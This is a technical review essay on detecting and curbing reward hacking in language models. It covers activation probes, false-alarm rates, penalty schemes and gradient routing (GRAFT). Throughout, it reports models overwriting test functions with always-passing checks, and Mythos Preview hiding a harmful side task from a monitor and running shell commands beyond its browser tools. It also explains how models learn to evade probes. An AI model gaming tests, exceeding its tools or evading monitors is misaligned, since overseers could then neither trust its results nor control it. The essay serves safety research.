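Persistent debugging is one likely source of false alarms. Mythos Preview's "desperate" vector, for instance, rose during the model's long but honest struggle with a broken tool. A detector that has learned to recognise long or difficult tasks, as many failure probes had, would also flag agents working honestly on such tasks. The misuse probe's low false-alarm rates on coding sessions do not rule this out for reward hacking, because that probe was meant to detect cyberattacks, which have little to do with failing tests.

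Authorised security work is the clearest measured case of false alarms. Alfano and colleagues gave their probe 750 harmless security requests, and it flagged 2.0% at the stricter setting and 5.7% at the looser one, about 22 and 10 times the rates for coding sessions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that such errors are hard to avoid because harmful requests about cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable requests about defending systems, and somewhat resemble even more common requests for code. When they chose thresholds for their probes at Google DeepMind, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated traffic. A reward-hacking detector might similarly flag an agent that a company has asked to repair its own test software.

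Reading or writing about a forbidden act can also raise the signal for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a verbalizer, a model that describes activations in words, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. In 50 transcripts of ordinary work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests for AI models. That is a rate of 4%, though a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. An agent that reviews code for reward hacking could set off similar false alarms, because it would spend its whole run on the topic that the detector is meant to recognise.

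Odd habits unrelated to cheating can also cause false alarms. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* describes an audit in which investigators looked for models that were deliberately underperforming. Deception probes correctly flagged one such model, but they also flagged harmless models that switched languages or overused double negatives. These false alarms and doubts about how to set the probes' thresholds made the results hard to trust.

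The false-positive rate also depends on where the honest runs come from. At its looser setting, the misuse probe flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from a synthetic test campaign, 6.9% from deployment and 19.3% from the testing company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain because there were few such conversations. A company that measured false alarms only on synthetic runs could expect nearly three times as many in deployment. Labelled examples from the new setting can help. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, adding 32 of them raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

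### Sorting the flags from a training run

During training, a false alarm usually takes up a reviewer's time but does not interrupt a customer's work, so developers can tolerate more of them. Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview. An automated system first found features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and the researchers added others that had stood out when they examined individual transcripts.

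They then sampled training transcripts at intervals and applied the top-1% rule described earlier. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers removed those where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. They filtered the remaining clusters for concerning behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

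In one transcript found this way, the model had to do a task in a web browser and decided its tools were not sufficient. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired as it considered and carried out this plan. Whether the flag was a false alarm depends on whether the task restricted the model to its browser tools or just didn't provide others.

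Anthropic does not report the precision of this process at any stage, and the percentile rule does not determine it. If training transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them however common hacking is. If 5% of transcripts contain hacks, a single feature can catch at most a fifth of them. If 0.01% do, at most one flag in 100 is right. With 50 independent features, about 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would exceed at least one threshold. Features for related concepts tend to fire together, so the real share would be lower, but the number of flags still helps explain why clustering is needed.

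The same system card reports that researchers applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 turns from 465 Claude Code transcripts of ordinary use. In seven turns, or 0.3%, they found signs that the model thought it was being tested, although its text never mentioned this. If all seven were errors, and errors were independent, about 40% of 200-turn runs would contain at least one. Nobody can verify what the model represented in those turns, so some of the seven may be correct readings. This rate for suspected testing also can't be used as the false-alarm rate of a reward-hacking signal, which might fire much more often in coding work, where tests and graders come up routinely.

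### What happens after an alarm

SecurityWeek reports that on OpenAI's internal systems, activation classifiers inspect every token a model generates, and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or destructive behaviour. High-priority alerts page the security and research teams, who must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also describes this rule.

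Under this rule, doubt is enough to stop the work, so both false and unclear alarms are disruptive. A high activation score is harder to check than a log entry showing that an agent opened a grading folder, because the score comes with no explanation. Long runs make the problem worse by giving a monitor more opportunities to raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a persistent model also has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

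There are few published figures on how long review takes, but the time can grow quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 honest runs a day, and one person needs 30 minutes to clear each false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, review takes five hours a day. At the 18% rate from the 200-turn example, it takes 90 hours a day, or more than 11 full-time reviewers.

Whether to stop a flagged run depends on the harm it might do. If *q* is the precision, *H* is the harm that stopping a hack prevents and *C* is the cost of interrupting an honest run, stopping is worthwhile when

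*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

*H* must be at least 2.5 times *C* at a precision of 29%, 11.5 times at 8%, and about 45 times at 2%. Even the last condition could easily hold for an agent that might delete a live database. It probably would not hold for one that might hardcode a few test answers, if a reviewer will read the code the next day anyway.

A second check is a less burdensome response to most alarms. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe sends the exchanges it flags to a language model that reads the text, and the final decision combines both scores. They ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it affect the responses. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage. The system would have refused 50 and cleared the other 99% or so of the flagged requests.

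The refusal rate of 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of requests the system refused wrongly, since some of the refused requests may have been harmful. Cunningham and colleagues write that an earlier system's use was limited by its 0.38% refusal rate and the computing power it needed, which gives an idea of what a company can accept. The 1% false-positive rate in the first example, which looks low on a test set, is more than twice that refusal rate.

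At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with two thresholds. The probe classifies cases where its score is very high or very low, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either one alone, though with wide error bars. A second check takes time, so a monitor may have to hold back an agent's command until the answer arrives. The probe itself adds much less delay. When Reflection AI's probe shared processors with a model serving 64 users, it reduced the model's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

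### When a cheaper check would do

A probe is worth its false alarms only if it catches hacks that simpler checks miss. In one small experiment, the probe caught no such hacks. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic problems. A bug planted in the grader made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, and the prompt showed this wrong number as a previous attempt's answer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

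A linear probe separated the hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. Checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt identified every hack, and the size of the answer alone reached an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance.

The experimenter then changed the grader to require at least four lines of working, hoping the model would learn to disguise the hack. Instead, the model learned to solve the problems honestly. This was one run of a tiny model, so larger models may well find disguises. The string match worked only because the experimenter knew about the bug. A company that knew about such a bug would fix it, so a probe would be most useful for loopholes nobody has found.

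Developers can check text for suspicious content without knowing the loophole. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three language models prompted to recognise cyber misuse. On single requests at the stricter setting, the language models wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 2.0% for the probe, although the probe caught more of the harmful ones. The probe did better in long agent conversations. At the looser setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the best language model, though it also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%). The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on about a million labelled passages and the language models had only a prompt.

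Text monitors raise false alarms too. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged about 2% of runs in which the agent did only its legitimate task. In other runs, agents had instructions to complete a harmful side task without the monitor noticing. When Opus 4.6 was the agent and could reason at length, it mentioned the side task in its reasoning on nearly every attempt, which exposed it. Mythos Preview mostly kept the side task out of its reasoning and completed it undetected in 4% to 5% of runs, the highest rate of any model Anthropic had tested.

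In such cases, activations can reveal what the text leaves out, as they did when Mythos Preview concealed its permissions exploit. There is broader evidence of this for awareness of being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it in its text. But in a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the text revealed this awareness more often than the verbalizer did, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens per response missed the short passages where the model discussed its suspicion.

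The researchers also studied a simple reward hack. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbalizer's descriptions did mention it. When the researchers steered the model with an edited description in which even numbers carried a penalty, it gave odd numbers much more often. The activations helped explain the hack, but checking whether the number was even was enough to detect it.

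Using a probe and a text classifier together may be better than choosing one. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a text classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, with all the systems set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. They chose the best weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

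## Whether the signals survive training pressure

A detector's error rate is measured on one version of a model and may change with further training. A probe's direction may stop representing what it did before, and the model may learn to evade a detector that affects its reward. The risk of evasion depends on how developers use the signal. They can leave it out of training, penalise attempts that show it, or use it to decide which weights to update after an attempt.

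### Training that ignores the signal

Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, so training gave the model no direct incentive to suppress them. On identical text, most emotion vectors were about as active in the final version as in the pretrained one, although vectors for careful personality types had become more active.

A feature can give steady readings and still become a worse alarm, because its effect on behaviour can change during training, as it often did in Anthropic's steering tests. Suppose a hack follows a certain reading on a risk feature in 40 of 100 runs. If later training teaches the model to refuse when it detects a risk, a hack might follow the same reading in only 5 of 100. The readings would look unchanged, but false alarms would rise from 60 to 95 in 100.

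Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that its monitoring uncovered, and such fixes can make a detector look worse over time. Suppose a set of training tasks has 100 loopholes, and the detector recognises when a model uses 60 of them. After developers close those 60, the detector misses every remaining hack, so its catch rate falls to zero even though neither the detector nor the model has changed.

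Wu and Tang measured drift directly. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one concept, on subjects other than coding. In a pair about a metric that counts closed support tickets, one speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything, and the other plans to fix the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 such pairs to get the "shortcut" direction. They used the same method to build directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

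They then rebuilt all three directions in a model that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning and in one that had learned to hack. Each new direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original, an angle of no more than about 8 degrees. A direction found before training would therefore still be almost exactly right afterwards.

This does not show that an alarm threshold would remain valid, since the scores of honest and hacking attempts could shift even if the direction stays fixed. The detector built by Ustaomeroglu and Qu is better evidence on that point, as it still detected hacks after 360 steps of training. An internal signal can outlast the hacking itself, as the PRIME score did under the gold reward.

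### How hacking took over in two small models

Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A program that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt didn't suggest it.

Hacking developed in three phases, and the pattern held across five repeats with each model. In roughly the first ten steps, the models replaced the test function in many attempts, but with real checks that their own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly left the tests unchanged and tried to solve the problems, usually without success. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this hack soon dominated.

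A developer who checked the hack rate only at step 15 might have concluded that the problem had gone away. Wu and Tang describe the first phase as failed hacking, but a model that writes genuine tests for its own code may just be programming normally. If so, the models first discovered hacking around step 25 rather than returning to it.

The cause of the final phase is clearer. When trained on easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never adopted the hack. Llama solved fewer of them and still adopted it. In another experiment, Wu and Tang limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also found that including easier problems can reduce hacking. Forecasts of hacking should therefore account for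 how often a model can earn its reward honestly.

The shortcut score rose with the hack rate but stayed level when the models could not overwrite the tests. It separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and coding style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. The deception score rose only modestly. The score for awareness of being evaluated rose in Phi-4-mini but hardly changed in Llama.

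The 0.97 figure may overstate how well the score recognises an individual hack. Hacks were far more common late in training, so if the comparison pooled attempts from different steps, any score that rose during training would also separate hacks from other attempts. Searching the program's text for a rewritten test function would also have found these hacks, without access to activations.

### Turning the score into a penalty

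Wu and Tang then used the shortcut score to change the reward. Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at each problem, here 16. It gives each attempt an advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σᵣ,

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

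The penalty depends on how an attempt's shortcut score compares with the rest of its group. If *z*ᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the group's average, the two versions of the penalty are

additive: *r*′ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α · max(*z*ᵢ, 0)

multiplicative: *r*′ᵢ = *r*ᵢ · (1 − α · σ(*z*ᵢ)) if *z*ᵢ > 0, and *r*′ᵢ = *r*ᵢ otherwise,

where α sets the strength and σ is the logistic function. A minimum value for the standard deviation keeps *z* from becoming huge when all the scores are nearly equal. The method computes the advantages from the penalised rewards.

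In the main experiments, α was 2. For a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and a *z* of 1, the additive version reduces the reward to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails the tests. The multiplicative version reduces it to 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6, which is less than the honest program's reward. The table shows the results after training. The share of problems solved comes from a separate test without access to the test function.

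| Training | Phi-4-mini: hack rate | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hack rate | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
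| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty also reduced the hack rate in two newer models, from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. The penalty's strength mattered, as Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time with α at 1. At that setting, the hack in the example would keep a reward of about 0.94, still more than an honest failure would earn, which may explain the high rate.

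The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, read only the text of each attempt and was asked in general terms whether the attempt exploited the evaluator. Its penalty left hack rates 7 to 9 percentage points higher than the best activation-based penalty did. That is a fairly small advantage for activations, and Wu and Tang give no error bars for the comparison.

### What the penalty leaves untested

These results show that penalising the signal can reduce hacking, but they do not show that the signal survives the penalty. Wu and Tang checked the stability of their directions only in models trained without the penalty. With the penalty, Phi-4-mini still hacked in a quarter of its attempts, and they do not report whether those hacks had high shortcut scores. If they did, a monitor could still catch them. Otherwise, the penalty had removed only the hacks that a monitor could detect.

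The formula could push training towards the worse outcome. Suppose two attempts at a problem are both successful hacks, with *z* scores of 1 and −1. Their rewards become −1.6 and 3.5, and their advantages −1 and 1, so the update makes the lower-scoring hack more likely. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average scores to avoid rewarding low ones, but calculating the advantages after the penalty rewards them anyway. This does little harm if the scores differ only by chance, but if one kind of hack reliably scores lower, training will favour it.

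It is also unclear which token the score comes from. Wu and Tang state that they take it from the last token of the prompt, but a language model computes that activation before it writes anything, so all 16 attempts at a problem would have the same score. Every *z* would be 0 and the penalty would have no effect. Comparing scores across problems would not fix the additive version, because subtracting the same amount from every attempt at a problem leaves their advantages unchanged. Since the penalty clearly had an effect, the score probably came from a token in the answer.

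Position matters for early warning because a score from the prompt would be available before the hack, while a score from the end of the answer would come after it. A prompt score could still be useful for tracking a model through training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* found evidence that changes in how a model represents the prompt are central to learning to hack. Its method penalizes the model when its token predictions on the prompt move away from those of the original model. The penalty does not apply to the answer, and the method needs no hack detector that the model could evade. It kept hack rates below 3% on three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100%.

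### Probes and other monitors in one benchmark

Wu and Tang did not test a probe trained on labelled hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduced a benchmark that allows this comparison. It trains Qwen3-4B in a coding environment with the same kind of loophole, a test function that the model can overwrite. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps and ended up hacking 79% of the time.

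The benchmark's first results, from December 2025, compare two responses to a flagged attempt. A penalty subtracts an amount equal to the reward for a correct answer, while screening leaves the attempt out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, and screening allowed 0.9%. Screening was weaker because the model could still overwrite the test function in attempts that solved the problem correctly. These attempts did not count as hacks, so training continued to reinforce the overwriting.

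Researchers trained the probe on activations from the original model and used it to set penalties. None of the three training runs learned to hack, and none contained more than three hacks, even though the probe classified only 80% of attempts correctly. Another monitor, made by reversing 10% of a perfect monitor's labels, was right 90% of the time, but the average hack rate with it was 15%, and one run learned to hack.

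The kind of error the probe made may explain this. A run had around 50,000 attempts and almost no hacks, so nearly all the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms, roughly 10,000 per run. If these were mainly attempts that resembled hacks, the penalty would also have discouraged the steps leading up to a hack. The benchmark's creators also suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking.

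Randomly reversed labels affect rewards differently. If a correct answer earns *R*, a hack earns 0.1*R* on average under the 90% monitor, because one hack in ten escapes the penalty. An honest failure earns −0.1*R* on average, because the monitor wrongly flags one in ten. On problems that the model cannot solve, hacking therefore still earns more on average than an honest attempt.

The probe succeeded, but it is still unclear whether its signal survives training. Each run had at most three hacks, so there were almost no examples on which to test whether the probe could recognise them later. False alarms are also a problem, since less accurate monitors generally led to worse coding performance, particularly when they were used for penalties.

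Later work with the same model found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate probes and language model judges, though not always. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* also reports that improved monitors reduced hack rates from 70–100% to 0% in a medical chat task and a biography-writing task.

### Keeping the lessons of a hack in removable weights

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that is useful early in training may later fail to detect hacking if its flags affect the reward. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and uses the flags to control where the model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called GRAFT, in detail.

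GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to each layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Both are active while the model makes attempts. Training updates both adapters after each attempt unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the forget adapter is updated, with an update twice as large. After training, developers delete the forget adapter.

The doubling keeps the flag from acting as a hidden penalty. Only half of the new weights are learning, so without the doubling the model would pick up flagged behaviour more slowly than unflagged behaviour, which would favour hacks that the monitor misses.

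GRAFT also calculates advantages for unflagged attempts differently, comparing their rewards with the average of the unflagged attempts instead of the average of all attempts. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the monitor flags the first two. The average of all four is 0.75, which would give the two unflagged attempts advantages of 0.25 and −0.75, so the retain adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. The average of the unflagged attempts is 0.5, which gives them advantages of 0.5 and −0.5.

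The researchers also train the retain adapter alone on separate "anchor" tasks that have no loophole, so that the model works once the other adapter is removed. Leaving this step out made no significant difference in the main experiment, but it ruined performance on the intended task in some smaller experiments.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and returned both a solution and the code for testing it. It could replace the test with one that always passed, remove the rule that each number be used once, or swap in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the always-passing test.

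With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using that hack but removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of attempts. The monitor would have detected no hacking. With GRAFT, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model's total hack rate was 1.6%, below its starting rate of 4.7%. It solved 79% of puzzles when hacking was impossible, compared with 60% before training. When the researchers deleted one adapter without having routed the flagged attempts, the hack rate was about 22%, so the lower rate depended on the flags.

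### Why the flags stay useful

In the puzzle experiment, training probably put little pressure on the model to find other hacks, because the one it already used earned the full reward. The monitor therefore kept detecting the hacks that occurred. A penalty on detected hacks removes their reward, which makes hacks the monitor misses more rewarding by comparison.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some smaller environments where the model kept using undetected hacks. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor did not detect "indeed", and penalties taught the model to use that word consistently. GRAFT did not push the model towards it, and deleting the forget adapter suppressed both detected and undetected hacks.

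Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may already make undetected hacks likely, leaving less for the retain adapter to learn, or may absorb most of the update from them. They have only limited evidence for either idea. The forget adapter seems to learn something broader than one trick. On LeetCode problems with a loophole added, the model hacked 39.6% of the time with this adapter and 9.9% without it. It mostly hacked by storing expected answers, a method absent from its training and impossible in the number puzzle. However, the adapter barely changed the hack rate in four of five variations on the prompts.

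In the test closest to the invented run, Ward and colleagues used GRAFT to train Qwen3-32B as a coding agent with up to 64 turns. The model learned from recorded runs instead of rewards. Half of these runs contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of the hacks. When given 99 new tasks with an instruction to cheat, the trained model hacked none of them, while the untrained model and a model trained only on the honest runs each hacked about 30%. Without the instruction, GRAFT had no clear advantage, since hacking was also below about 5% with most of the other methods. The researchers trained only one model per method, and recorded runs cannot show whether an agent would change its hacks in response to a monitor.

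GRAFT also has drawbacks. Some useful skills may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. If the model starts hacking on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Developers must also let the model keep hacking throughout training, which may be acceptable when the hack is rewriting an arithmetic test, but not when an agent might break out of its sandbox.

### Using activations to choose the weights

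GRAFT shows a way to use flags without rewarding evasion, but the monitors in these reinforcement learning experiments were simple checks of the model's output, so it does not show that an activation signal would be good enough to supply the flags. A false alarm could be less harmful than under a penalty, since the model would lose a useful lesson when the forget adapter was deleted, but training would not teach it to avoid the honest solution. Still, too many false alarms would move much of what the model had learned into the forget adapter.

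*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tested activation directions for this purpose on an adapted version of the December 2025 benchmark. It scored them by F0.5, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to precision than to catching every hack. In the model's main activations, a direction built from handwritten examples scored 0.37, one built from the model's own examples scored 0.33, and the contrast between vampires and werewolves scored 0.26. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69.

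This is much less encouraging than Wu and Tang's AUROC of 0.97 on a similar loophole. The two measures are not directly comparable, because an F score falls when hacks are rare and AUROC does not. The models and directions also differed. But the gap is a reason to test Wu and Tang's direction on attempts from a single training step, where a general rise in the score over time could not inflate its AUROC.

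The author then used the direction to set the starting weights of two adapters so that one would learn to hack more readily, without flagging any attempts. Deleting that adapter after training reduced the hack rate from 52.9% to 19.5%, but the model solved only 17.2% of problems. When the author reversed the direction, the final hack rate was 22%, so the correct direction may have contributed little. The experiments were small, with about 32 attempts per training step.

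Ward and colleagues tested another use of activations, called preventative steering. They added a hacking direction to the model's activations during training and then removed it, on the theory that training would put less pressure on the weights to produce the behaviour. In the number puzzle, this reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the trained model solved 36.3%, compared with 60.5% before training.
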